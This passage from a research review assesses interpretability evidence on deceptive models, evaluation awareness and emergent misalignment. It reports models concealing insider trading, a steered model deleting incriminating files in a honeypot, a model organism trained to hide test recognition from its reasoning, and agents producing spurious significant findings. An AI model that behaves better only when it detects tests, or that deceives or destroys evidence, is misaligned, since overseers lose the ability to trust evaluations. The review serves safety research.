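Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detectors that closely match the weak and strong forms. The weak hope is that a detector adds useful evidence to a wider audit, even if it responds to something only correlated with lying. The strong hope is that it can support statements such as "this model does not believe it has goal G, with at least 95% probability". They consider the weak hope plausible and the strong one well out of reach. They did not train a model to evade the detectors, and such training would probably make detection harder.

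### Can a false answer show that a model meant to deceive?

A deception study can be flawed before anyone trains a probe if researchers label an answer deceptive only because it is false. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) describes four mistaken inferences and tests them on Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B.

| Observation | Mistaken inference | What the experiments found |
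|---|---|---|
| The model names the number it "secretly chose" earlier | It had already chosen that number | Answers were spread over all ten options, unless the prompt had stated the choice |
| The model gives a false answer | It preferred that answer | Random sampling sometimes picked a false answer that the model had ranked lower |
| The model prefers a false answer | It prefers it because the answer misleads someone | The preference for concealment was 33 percentage points higher for Gemma and 13 for Qwen when the recipient did not already know the truth |
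| The model follows a deceptive strategy | It devised the strategy itself | Stating the strategy in the prompt raised the preference for concealment by 48 and 24 points, compared with stating only a goal and the circumstances |

The third experiment provides some evidence of a deceptive mechanism. The model played a trader who had used inside information and was answering a manager's question about it. Whether the manager already knew changed the model's preference, even with no money at stake. But the size of the effect depended heavily on whether the question was in positive or negative form. The effect was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen with the positive form, and 8 and 1 with the negative form. A study that used only one form could therefore have reported a large effect or almost none.

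Shkolnikov preregistered four of the five experiments. For the other, on where the strategy came from, he fixed the design beforehand but settled the analysis rules after data collection had begun. He also reports the study's problems. In the secret-number experiment, one analysis had incorrectly matched records from different conditions, so he reran it and retracted his earlier interpretation. The corrected result was narrower, but the main finding held. The fifth experiment was meant to show why the manager's knowledge matters. Its first run failed the checks that the model had registered what the manager knew, and a revised version was inconclusive.

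These disclosures let readers separate planned tests from later interpretation, which is rarely possible in this field. The results still need replication, since they all come from one researcher, two models and a few artificial scenarios.

Shkolnikov argues that no existing experiment shows that a deceptive goal belongs to the model itself, because the prompt or the training data could have supplied it. A safety team may not need to settle this, since a model that conceals insider trading does harm wherever the goal came from. The goal's origin matters more for a claim that the model will pursue the same goal in other settings.

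### Grading the claims

In the table below, "partly" means that the result varies a great deal or that an important control is missing.

| Claim | Other specifications | Different data | Suitable null | Independent hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Refusal, weak:** moving activations along a direction changes how often a model refuses | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| **Refusal, strong:** one direction is the mechanism of refusal | No | No | No | No |
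| **Deception probe, weak:** a probe can detect lies that a prompt asks for | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| **Deception probe, strong:** a probe shows whether a model believes what it says | No | No | No | No |
| **Deceptive mechanism, weak:** a model's preference for concealment depends on what the recipient knows | Partly | Untested | Partly | Untested |
| **Deceptive mechanism, strong:** the model has a deceptive goal of its own | No | Untested | No | Untested |

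The weak refusal claim only partly passes the null check because random features are an easier control to beat than directions built from harmless topics. The strong refusal claim fails the check because the standard comparison cannot distinguish refusal from harm.

A deception probe's grade depends on how it is used. A company that wants to catch one known kind of lie can train a probe for it and measure the probe's error rate on realistic examples. An auditor looking for an unknown kind of lie has no such examples, so a low score from a probe would be poor evidence that the model is honest.

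## Do findings about evaluation awareness and misaligned personas survive a change of analysis?

A model can defeat a safety test without lying, by recognising the test and behaving better than it would elsewhere. Researchers call this recognition *evaluation awareness*, and developers now cite evidence from inside their models when they judge whether good behaviour depends on it.

Evaluation awareness can affect outside assessments of frontier models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model too often mentioned that it was being tested. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible, and recommended investigating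 evaluation awareness more deeply.

A model's transcripts are a poor guide to whether it recognises that it is being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison by the UK AI Security Institute. When asked after each conversation, Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of tests, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But it mentioned the possibility of a test unprompted in only 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0%. Anyone who read only the transcripts would have concluded that awareness was falling.

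### How to find the direction and suppress it

The usual recipe comes from Hua and colleagues (2025). They wrote 16 pairs of prompts that differ only in framing, such as "You are talking to an AI evaluator" and "You are talking to a real user". The steering vector $v$ is the average difference between the paired activations at the last token, and the researcher adds it at a chosen strength:

$$v = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16}\left(a_i^{\text{test}} - a_i^{\text{real}}\right), \qquad a \leftarrow a + \alpha\, m\, \frac{v}{|v|}$$

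Here $m$ is the average length of the activations at that layer and α is the strength. A negative α pushes the model away from "this is a test".

Anthropic's researchers also used SAE features for Opus 4.5. They listed the features that best separated two sets of transcripts, such as tests the model had recognised as tests and those it had not, then picked notable ones by hand. Features chosen this way have all the weaknesses of any feature that ranks first in a contrast.

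### What Anthropic found in its own models

A *system card* is a developer's published report on its tests of a new model. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) reports that the model took no misaligned actions in three kinds of scenario designed to tempt it. Because the model also often wrote that the scenarios looked like tests, Anthropic suppressed several awareness directions and ran the scenarios again.

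| Scenario | Mentioned a test, unsteered | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Misaligned actions, awareness suppressed | Older model (Claude Sonnet 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 8–9% with the most effective directions, 0–5% with most | About 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | A few percent at most | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | Not given |

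In one honeypot, the model could delete incriminating files without being seen. It refused emphatically when unsteered, but with one direction suppressed it did its routine work and then deleted the files.

Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depends partly on evaluation awareness, but that the model is also better behaved than its predecessor, Sonnet 4. The honeypots are weak evidence for that improvement. The steered model took eight misaligned actions in 100 prompts, which is compatible with a true rate between about 4% and 15%, so it may have been no better than Sonnet 4. The sabotage scenarios are much stronger evidence that Sonnet 4.5 is better behaved.

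As a control, Anthropic steered with ten random SAE features. These also reduced talk of tests, but by less, and they produced no misaligned actions. This is useful evidence that the result was not just damage from strong steering, but ten features is a small sample. If a quarter of all random features caused some misaligned actions, a sample of ten would still include none of them about 6% of the time. Also, the random features had the same length as the chosen SAE features, but Anthropic did not standardise the length of the directions built from pairs of prompts. The file-deletion example came from one of those directions, so it has no matched control.

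Anthropic chose the steering strength "ad hoc", aiming for the largest visible effect that did not garble the output, and says that more systematic methods are needed. It also tested whether the features matter without steering, a check that many steering studies omit. On 1,000 unsteered answers from an earlier version of the model, the features' activations predicted which answers would be misaligned slightly better than chance, even when the model had not mentioned a test. However, they explained little of the variation.

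Two months later, Anthropic used the same control for the Claude Opus 4.5 card, with less reassuring results. It suppressed evaluation awareness at the model's middle layer with a strength of 0.25. Misaligned behaviour in automated audits rose modestly, but random features had a similar, weaker effect. Anthropic inferred that some of the rise came from pushing the model into an unusual state. On tests of sycophancy and of willingness to help deceive a user, random features sometimes moved the score as much as the awareness directions did, and some awareness directions made the model better behaved. A blackmail scenario was the only test where some awareness directions caused a slight rise in misaligned behaviour and the random features did not.

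The comparison with random features makes the effect in the audit results look small and partly artificial. Without it, a reader would have taken the results as confirming the Sonnet 4.5 finding. Anthropic judged that evaluation awareness mattered less in Opus 4.5, but warned that the directions and tests differed between the two system cards.

The 2026 cards report similar findings. In a passage of the Opus 4.6 card that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), Anthropic reported that suppressing evaluation awareness made the model modestly more willing to cooperate with misuse and had limited effects elsewhere. Anthropic suggested that the model might be more willing to help with misuse in real life than in tests, or that wondering whether it is being tested might be part of how it spots misuse in any setting. Mowshowitz remarks that it shouldn't be hard to find out which. By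 June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use, and that this had so far affected its behaviour only modestly.

### What a fair steering control looks like

A storytelling experiment shows how much steering along a random direction can change a model's output. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on the activations of OLMo-3.1-32B to predict whether the next event in a story would change a relationship between characters. They then steered the model along the probe's direction and, with equal strength, along one random direction perpendicular to it, generating 100 stories per condition.

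| Change in the share of social events (percentage points) | Strength 16 | Strength 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Towards social events | +17.1 | +26.1 |
| Away from social events | −24.4 | −32.7 |
| One random direction | −6.6 | −7.8 |

The random direction lowered the share by about a quarter as much as the direction meant to lower it. The main finding still holds, because the intended directions had much larger effects and could both raise and lower the share. But an effect of 8 points, the size of Anthropic's honeypot result, would have been indistinguishable from the effect of this one random direction. The two experiments measure different things, so this does not refute Anthropic's result, but it does show that researchers cannot assume a random direction has no effect.

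Jung and colleagues rightly call their single random direction a limited control, because one draw can't show how much the effects of random directions vary. An 8-point effect is remarkable if random directions typically move a behaviour by 1 point, but ordinary if they typically move it by 7. By the same counting rule as for randomised networks, an effect stronger than that of every random direction tested is significant at the 5% level only if there are at least 19 of them. Nineteen are enough for one direction chosen in advance, but a laboratory that tries ten awareness directions and reports the strongest should compare it with the strongest from each of at least 19 sets of ten random directions, or 190 directions in total. This takes a lot of computation with long audits but is quite feasible with short prompts.

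The random directions also have to match the real one in everything except meaning, including length, layer, token positions and how the researcher tunes their strength. Random SAE features are a reasonable match for a chosen SAE feature. For a direction built from pairs of prompts, a closer match would be a direction built the same way from unrelated prompts, such as "You are talking to a nurse" and "You are talking to a teacher". The study of 11 refusal directions lacked this kind of control.

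Researchers should treat broken outputs the same way in every condition. Anthropic sensibly excluded garbled transcripts from its Sonnet 4.5 analysis, but if steering with one direction garbles more transcripts than steering with another, the remaining transcripts are no longer comparable. Jung and colleagues kept every story and reported how many were broken.

Steering in both directions is an easy extra check. When Jung and colleagues tried their method on Gemma-4-31B, the probe predicted social events about as well as it had in OLMo. But at strength 8, steering towards social events lowered their share by 12 points, and steering away lowered it by 14. Most of the stories had also degenerated. Steering only away from social events would have made the method appear to work. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) describes a related problem, in which a direction that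 separates two concepts well produces the opposite of the intended behaviour when used for steering.

### Layers, strengths and judges

Academic studies use open models, so they can vary what the system cards mostly hold fixed. Heidari and colleagues built the direction from the same 16 pairs in six models. At each model's best layer, it separated test questions from real conversations with an AUROC above 0.7. At several other layers the AUROC fell below 0.5, so the direction pointed the wrong way. In Nemotron, the direction worked only in the earliest layers when the researchers used only the last token. When they averaged over all tokens instead, it separated the two sets of prompts in the middle layers, but in reverse.

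They then steered four of the models at one layer at a time and had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 score how clearly each answer showed awareness of a test, from 0 to 3. The largest increase was about 1.5 points in Qwen3-8B, 0.7 in Olmo3-7B and 0.2 in Olmo3-32B. In Qwen3-32B the effect was irregular, and some combinations of layer and strength produced empty answers. These are the best results from a sweep, so they somewhat overstate the effect. They also used much stronger steering than Anthropic did with Opus 4.5, with strengths of up to 0.6 in Qwen3-32B and 1.0 or more in the Olmo models.

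Heidari and colleagues compared their probe with random directions. The probe was clearly better at telling tests from conversations, but hardly better at predicting which answers would mention a test. They report no random-direction control for steering, where it matters most.

The judge's rubric made the largest difference. The team had the same GPT-5.4 score the unsteered answers again using a looser rubric, from 0 to 100. For the fully trained Olmo models, GPT-5.4 found some sign of awareness in 3% to 6% of answers with the strict rubric and 57% to 67% with the loose one. In most of the extra cases, the models reasoned about an assigned role without mentioning a test, so the strict rubric was better. But a laboratory that had written only the loose rubric could have reported that most answers showed evaluation awareness. The team has scored the steered answers only with the strict rubric.

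Prompt format matters too, especially in small models. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six models with up to about 14 billion parameters whether prompts were tests, and categorised their reasons. In models below 5 billion parameters, over 90% of the reasons concerned formatting and artificial-looking details. Near 12 billion, the share was about 60%, and more of the reasons involved recognising a known benchmark or considering the purpose of the question. A direction found in a small model may therefore represent multiple-choice layout more than evaluation awareness.

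Singh and Chaudhary also tried to change the models' answers on 200 prompts that the models had confidently called tests. Steering alone switched 15.5% to 41% of the answers, depending on the model. Rewriting the prompts to look less like tests switched 39% to 59.5%, and doing both switched 63% to 78%. Because every answer started as "test", any change counted as a success, and steering that merely made a model answer at random would switch about half of them. They don't describe a control that steers in random directions, so the steering figures are hard to interpret.

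*Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) steered Qwen3-32B on 55 safety prompts chosen because they had elicited the most awareness, so its results may not carry over to ordinary prompts. Steering towards awareness also occasionally made the model respond as if its task were to *administer* an evaluation. The grader at first counted these answers as evaluation-aware, so the researchers added a second filter to remove them.

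### A model whose awareness leaves a mark

None of these studies could check whether a model had privately recognised a particular prompt as a test. Donnelly and colleagues built a model for which they could, at least approximately. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of models that add the symbol § to an answer whenever they believe someone is evaluating them. Further training taught the model to stop discussing tests in its reasoning but keep the symbol. (Researchers call a model with a deliberately planted trait a *model organism*.)

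The percentage of answers containing the symbol, shown in the table, depended strongly on what the prompt said about testing. The steering direction is again the one from the 16 pairs.

| Prompts | No steering | Told it is a test | Told it is not a test | Steered towards "test" | Steered towards "real use" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 99.7 | 99.9 | 0.1 | 99.9 | 90.6 |
| Harmful requests (HarmBench) | 5.0 | 94.3 | 0.0 | 40.8 | 0.2 |
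| Real conversations (WildChat) | 14.8 | 62.1 | 0.2 | 37.5 | 0.9 |

Steering along the direction can therefore change awareness, or at least this sign of it. But on exam questions, steering away from "test" left the symbol in 90.6% of answers, even though one sentence in the prompt had removed it almost completely. This makes the reassuring results in the system cards harder to interpret, because a model that still behaves well after a developer suppresses an awareness direction may do so because it still recognises the test.

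The same direction failed as a detector. Its median AUROC for predicting the symbol just before the model began to reason was 0.49 across four sets of prompts. The best of ten probes reached 0.66. The Jacobian Lens, which translates activations into words the model is disposed to produce, reached 0.72, and an Activation Oracle, a copy of the model trained to answer questions about activations, reached 0.63. The team picked the best versions using the same scores, so even these results are biased upward.

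The result was very different on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning problems, where the 16-pair direction scored 0.93. But the prompts in that set begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and this first word alone predicts the symbol with an AUROC of 0.97. A researcher who tested only this benchmark could have published the direction as an excellent awareness detector when it was only picking up the prompt template.

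The symbol is an imperfect label. It appeared mostly on prompts where the original model would have remarked on an exam-like question (a correlation of 0.42). It was slightly less common than elsewhere on prompts where the original model would have suspected a test of its *intentions* (−0.09), which is the kind of suspicion that matters in a honeypot. The failed detectors might do better on this second kind, but testing that would require an organism trained to mark it.

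### A persona inside the model

Developers also use evidence from inside a model to explain why it starts behaving badly. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave hostile or harmful answers to about 20% of selected questions unrelated to code. They called this broad bad behaviour after narrow training *emergent misalignment*.

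OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) looked for the cause with an SAE trained on GPT-4o's activations. The researchers compared each feature's average activation before and after harmful fine-tuning and shortlisted the 1,000 features whose activation had increased most. They then steered with these to see which affected misalignment, and ten stood out. The strongest was active mainly on quotations from morally dubious characters, so they named it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original model produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models made such answers less frequent.

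Choosing features by their steering effect is better than ranking them by activation alone, but it also selects the strongest of 1,000 results. A suitable null would be the strongest effects found by running the same search on 1,000 features whose activation had not increased, with the same limit on incoherent answers.

The broader finding has held up well with other methods, models and data. *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025) subtracted average activations, instead of using an SAE, to find a direction in a misaligned version of Qwen2.5-14B. The same direction could be used to suppress misalignment in versions trained on different harmful data. *Persona Vectors* (2025) built directions for traits such as "evil" from contrasting instructions in two smaller models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. How far fine-tuning moved a model along a trait's direction correlated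 at 0.76 to 0.97 with how strongly the model then showed that trait.

None of this establishes that the model has adopted a character. A general direction for harmful text would give much the same steering results, and villains in fiction would activate it strongly. Researchers could distinguish the two by testing whether the feature responds more to a villain making small talk than to a neutral manual containing dangerous instructions, as a persona feature should. Another missing check is to retrain the SAE with new seeds and see whether the feature returns, since OpenAI's evidence comes from only one SAE. Outsiders can't do this for GPT-4o because its weights are private.

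### Grading the weak and strong forms

These grades use the same four checks as those for refusal and deception.

| Claim | Other specifications | Different data | Suitable null | Independent hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Awareness, weak:** steering along a direction changes how often a model shows that it recognises a test | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| **Awareness, strong:** a direction reveals whether a model has privately recognised a test | No | No | Partly | No |
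| **Behaviour, weak:** suppressing awareness makes some models behave worse on some tests | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| **Behaviour, strong:** a model with awareness suppressed behaves as it would in real use | No | Untested | No | Untested |
| **Persona, weak:** a few directions can raise or lower emergent misalignment | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| **Persona, strong:** fine-tuning makes a model misaligned by activating a toxic character | Untested | Partly | Untested | Untested |

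Independent research only partly supports the weak behavioural claim because the results conflict. According to Donnelly and colleagues, one group found that steering evaluation awareness shifts safety-relevant behaviour, but the size and direction of the shift varied across models. Another found that adding or removing statements of awareness in a model's reasoning had at most small effects on its answers.

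Developers would most like to make the strong behavioural claim, but it has not been checked against real use. A developer could build test scenarios from requests similar to those of actual users, then measure whether suppressing awareness in the tests brings the model's behaviour closer to its behaviour with those users. If intervening on random directions brings it just as close, the effect is not specific to the awareness direction.

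## Which safeguards work, and what do they cost?

Several checks missing from studies of refusal, deception and evaluation awareness, such as steering with twenty random directions instead of one, would take little extra work. Researchers have also proposed more general safeguards, most of them in 2026. Each addresses a particular fault, so a researcher can put in the work to apply one correctly and still be wrong for a different reason.

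### Keeping what recurs

If small changes in the analysis produce different circuits, a researcher can repeat the search many times and keep only the parts that recur. *CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) does this for *attribution graphs*, which show how learned features, similar to those of an SAE, influence one another and the output on a single prompt. These graphs are too large to read, so researchers delete the weak nodes and edges, and they have to choose one threshold for nodes and another for edges.

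CIRCUS prunes one graph with several pairs of node and edge thresholds, counts how many of the pruned versions contain each edge, and keeps the edges that appear in all of them. If each pair deleted the same edges as the last plus some others, this would give the same result as pruning once with the strictest pair. Parekh therefore combined strict node thresholds with loose edge thresholds, and vice versa.

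Pruning with nine different pairs of thresholds produced graphs with an average pairwise overlap of only about a third. The edges common to all nine graphs still carried 81% of the full graph's total edge weight in Gemma-2-2B and 89% in Llama-3.2-1B. In a test on 20 prompts, patching the nodes in this common circuit moved the output 57% as far as patching all the nodes in the combined graphs, compared with 20% for an equal number of random nodes. The whole procedure adds 0.19 seconds, or 5.5%, to an analysis.

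CIRCUS takes so little extra effort that there is little reason not to use it, but the result depends on the list of settings. With nine pairs of thresholds, the common circuit beat an equal number of random edges on 37 of 50 Gemma prompts, but with five pairs it did so on only 20. CIRCUS also varies only the pruning thresholds, far fewer choices than Mahale varied. An error in the original graph would appear in every pruned version of it. Parekh tested only short factual prompts and offers no guarantee about how many surviving edges are false.

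The method in *Certified Circuits* varies the examples instead of the settings, and does come with a guarantee:

1. Delete each example from the dataset with probability *p*, and search for a circuit using the rest.
2. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often the search selects each edge.
3. Keep an edge if the search selects it in more than a share τ of the runs, with 99.9% confidence. Leave out all the others, including those on which the runs disagree.

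The decision about an edge that passes would then come out the same way after any *r* changes to the dataset, where a change adds, removes or replaces one example:

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

With the team's usual settings for image models, *p* = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, *r* is 1, so the guarantee covers a change to a single picture. Raising *p* to 0.99 would extend it to 59 changes, but each search would use only about 1% of the examples, so this works only with a large dataset.

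On IOI in GPT-2 small, the certified circuit needed 12.9% of the model's edges to reach 100% accuracy, while the ordinary search needed 30%. On the task with dates, the figures were 1% and 4%. The team tuned *p* and τ for each task and reported the best combination, which makes the method look somewhat better than it is. Because the software reuses intermediate results, 1,000 searches take only about 2.4 times as long as one.

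The image results are harder to interpret. On one set of difficult photographs, the full model was right 7% of the time and the certified circuits were right 94% of the time. A circuit that is so much more accurate than the model is a poor description of it. The team tested each circuit only on pictures of its own class, so a "crocodile" circuit that answered "crocodile" to everything would score 100%.

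Neither method shows that a circuit is correct, because a search that returned the same ten edges for any data would be perfectly stable. Instability is a reason to reject an edge. *Certified Circuits* itself warns that readers may mistake a certified circuit for a complete account of the model.

### Testing after a search

A stable result can still have an inflated score if the researcher picked it from many candidates. The usual remedy is to choose the result on some prompts and test it on others. This is easy when a template can generate more prompts, but hard when examples are scarce, as with real cases of deception.

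*Selective inference* lets the researcher use all the data both to choose an analysis and to test it, then corrects the *p*-value for the choice. The size of the correction depends on how much a good-looking result raised the chance that the researcher would report the analysis. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) gives a simple example. An analyst has two analyses and reports the first with probability 1 − *p*, where *p* is its *p*-value, so the analyst is more likely to report it when *p* is small. If there is no effect, *p* falls below 0.05 in 5% of all datasets, but in 9.75% of the datasets where the analyst reports the first analysis. The corrected value is $2p - p^2$, which turns 0.05 into 0.0975.

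In general, the corrected *p*-value is $p \times \lambda$, where λ is the chance of choosing the analysis when its result looks at least this good, divided by the chance of choosing it overall. Calculating λ is hard for human researchers because they can seldom say what they would have done with different data.

Researchers also tend to check their results as they come in, for example after 100 prompts, then continue if the answer is unclear and stop once the score is convincing. An ordinary 95% confidence interval doesn't allow for this, because it assumes the researcher fixed the number of prompts beforehand. An *anytime-valid* interval stays valid however often the researcher looks. Asiaee applied such intervals to patching and ablation scores in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (July 2026).

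The simplest version divides the 5% error allowance among all possible stopping points. For a score between 0 and 1, this gives a margin of ±0.070 after 2,000 tests, compared with ±0.030 if the researcher had fixed the number of tests in advance.

A tighter version works like a series of bets. For each possible value of the true average, an imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets that the scores will differ from that value. If the value is right, the bets are fair, and the gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. The method rules out every value for which the gambler reaches $20. When the scores vary little, it rules out wrong values after fewer tests. In Asiaee's IOI experiment, the margin after 2,000 tests was about ±0.005.

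Asiaee tested five IOI circuits with between 3 and 13 heads by copying their activations from the original prompt into the corrupted one. Each restored 96% to 97% of the logit difference on average. It took only 102 to 118 tests to establish that the true figure was at least 90%, and 357 to 1,545 to establish that it was at least 95%. A researcher who scans all 144 heads for the best one can divide the error allowance by 144, which raises the betting test's threshold from $20 to $2,880.

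This takes few tests, so it is practical even for larger models. But all five circuits passed, so the certificate can't be used to determine which heads belong in the circuit. The score also counts anything above full recovery as exactly full, which hides circuits that overshoot. In another experiment, Asiaee simplified a network that recognises handwritten digits and swapped some of its internal values between images. The simplified version matched the original 99% of the time when each value had a 10% chance of being swapped, and 69% when the chance was 50%. An analyst could put a narrow, valid interval around either number. As Asiaee acknowledges, the method estimates the chosen score reliably but can't show that the score reflects the mechanism.

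### What null controls miss

Comparing a trained network with random ones, or SAE features with knockoffs, guards against finding structure where there is none. In October 2026, *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* tested how much researchers can conclude from such comparisons.

One experiment compared two checks on proposed mappings between the activations of two language models. The first check, based on common similarity scores, accepted 12 of 20 deliberately broken mappings. One of those scores compares the two sets of activations without using the mapping, so scrambling the mapping doesn't change the score. The second, stricter check disturbed one model, used the mapping to carry the disturbance over to the other, and tested whether the second model's output changed in the same way. It rejected all 20 broken mappings and accepted all four genuine ones.

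In the SAE experiment, the researchers trained SAEs for two small Pythia models on 60% of the text, labelled the features on another 20%, and tested the labels on the last 20%. A feature's label was the next word most over-represented when the feature was active, and the guard required that word to be more than four times as common as usual. The guard rejected all 16 null features, but with so few, a guard that let through 17% of such features would still have a 5% chance of rejecting them all.

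The researchers then ablated the 150 features with the strongest associations from each of four layers. They counted a label as supported if ablation hurt predictions of the labelled word significantly more than other predictions. Ablation supported the labels of 45% of these features, compared with 0.5% of control features that had similar activity but other labels. The guard therefore helps to select useful features, although more than half of those tested failed the ablation test.

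The other 55% of labels may still be correct. The researchers checked the ablation test on directions that should affect the chosen word. It detected 90% of them in the smaller model, but in the larger one it often gave the wrong sign, so a failure there is weak evidence against a label. A second test, which activated features where they are normally inactive, supported 65% of the labels, and 70% passed at least one of the two tests.

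The three-way split also left 191 of the 600 selected features untested, because their labels were too rare in the final 20% of the text. Those could easily include the features a safety researcher cares about most.

### Committing in advance

All these methods leave researchers free to try several and report the most flattering result. *Preregistration* addresses this by having researchers publish their hypotheses and analysis plan before they collect data. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) says that preregistered studies of people tend to report smaller effects and more null results. That would be expected if preregistration works, but more careful researchers may also be more likely to preregister.

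Vaccaro argues that the low cost of experiments on language models strengthens the case for a public plan. The expense of recruiting human volunteers limits how many versions of an experiment a researcher can try, but a researcher studying a language model can try hundreds and leave no record of them. Horton and colleagues had objected in 2023 that a public plan seems pointless when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, because anyone who doubts the result can run another.

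Vaccaro tested whether language models show *anchoring*, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards it. Across 2,430 specifications, the results ranged from a strong pull towards the number to a strong push away from it. A researcher could even have picked three models that showed the same effect and presented them as a robustness check. Publishing the code wouldn't reveal this selection, because the code reproduces only the reported analysis.

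The reply is convincing, and it applies equally to patching experiments. A researcher could still explore first and then register whatever worked. Vaccaro's template therefore includes a question about how many prompts and models the researcher tried beforehand, but a researcher could answer it falsely.

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes registering an analysis before the model it will be tested on exists, which makes cheating harder because researchers can't tune the analysis to that model. They develop the analysis on current models, register it along with rules for which future models qualify, and run the decisive test on the first qualifying model released afterwards.

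The team tried this on two questions with known answers: how many peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI (presumably none), and how often the later of two consecutive days in a food diary had fewer calories (half the time). It ran 11 configurations on 20 models and counted a result as false if it was at least three percentage points too high. The false result did not reappear with the next model in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews and 32 of 44 for the diaries. The team also preregistered its own experiment, in which six of seven false results did not reappear with the next model. The median wait for a new model was about 10 days. Real effects were about as likely to reappear with the next model as in a repeat with the same one.

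The threshold for the diaries was lenient. With 100 pairs of days, fair coin tosses would reach 53% about 31% of the time, so the next model would block 69% of false results even if it guessed at random. The observed 73% is close to that, which suggests that the false results hardly carry over and that a stricter threshold would let fewer through by chance.

The proposal suits general claims in interpretability, such as that a given recipe will find a refusal direction in any chat model. It doesn't suit claims about particular heads in GPT-2 small. Another model has different heads, so if such a claim fails there, the models may simply differ. Researchers would also have to wait for new models with open weights.

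A test fixed in advance can still be uninformative. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, set four numerical thresholds before analysing a tiny transformer that tracks nested brackets. The model's outputs missed the first by a factor of 1.74, so McCann had to report a failure instead of quietly weakening the claim. The other three tests passed trivially. The proposed explanation was a tidied copy of the trained model, so its weights matched by construction. The method originally planned for predicting the effects of patching reached a correlation of at most 0.585, against a threshold of 0.99, and McCann then switched to one that is mathematically bound to match the measured effects. He describes these passes as sanity checks. When he applied the tests to independently trained copies of the model, where they could fail, the correlations were only 0.52 to 0.69.

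### Auditing after publication

Some faults in a finding emerge only when other researchers examine it. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism. A third paper later found that both explanations were partly right but could not be compared because of the methods used.

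Lan and colleagues propose a shared platform where researchers can post failed replications, small counterexamples and criticisms, which are now scattered across forums and chat servers. The community would turn the recurring lessons into guidelines, and auditors would trace each claim to the experiments and assumptions it depends on. They cite precedents such as the reporting standard for microarray experiments in biology. They want only minimal requirements, and warn that a checklist can create a false sense of rigour.

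There is no evidence yet that this would work, and the platform would depend on people giving their time to other people's findings. Mahale's filability rule is narrower but easier to enforce, because it produces a number.

Two smaller audits show what reviewers could look for. *Position* (2026) examined ten well-known papers, including those on the IOI circuit and ACDC. It argues that anyone making a causal claim should state the assumptions under which the experiment would single out their explanation. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers with the strength of the methods behind them. The team used language models to classify the claims, and 84% of the classifications it checked needed no correction. Such audits could therefore come to require fairly little manual work.

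### When the analyst is an AI agent

AI agents can now write and run hundreds of analyses on their own, which makes both honest checking and selective reporting much easier. The evidence so far comes from economics and management, but agents that analyse survey data can also run patching experiments.

In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (November 2026) gave 150 AI agents the same stock market data and six hypotheses. The agents disagreed for much the same reasons as human analysts, such as whether to measure trading volume in shares or dollars, although they tried a narrower range of methods. Written reviews by other agents barely reduced the disagreement. Showing the agents the five top-rated reports reduced it a lot, but largely because the agents copied those reports. Agreement between AI analysts is therefore weak evidence if they have seen one another's work or share the same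 habits.

Gao and Xiao then built a system for running multiverse analyses. One agent lists the choices behind a published result, a second rejects the indefensible options before anyone sees an estimate, a third runs the rest, and a fourth checks the work. They applied it to ten published papers, producing 1,755 estimates. The effects usually kept their published direction but often lost statistical significance. For two papers, no valid specification gave a significant result in the published direction.

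Reanalysing each paper took hours of agent time and cost tens of dollars. The human study that inspired the stock market experiment took the equivalent of 27 years of work. Cost is therefore no longer a good reason to report only one specification. But the agent that decides which options are defensible has great influence, and for three of the ten papers it rejected the main choice made in the original analysis. A human expert should check those decisions.

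Gunsilius and colleagues studied the opposite use by giving agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asking for a compelling, defensible finding. Four frontier agents reported a significant result between 54% and 98% of the time. Some tried to correct for the number of tests, but this didn't help, because they had also used the data to decide which tests to count.

Unlike a human, an agent can start again with no memory of what it found, so the researcher can measure λ. The researcher draws many smaller samples from the data, runs the agent's chosen analysis on each, and sorts them by whether that analysis looks good. A fresh copy of the agent then chooses an analysis for each sample. In one experiment, fresh copies chose the original analysis in 10.1% of the samples where it looked good and 0.31% of those where it didn't. The median λ was 19, which would turn a *p*-value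 of 0.01 into 0.19.

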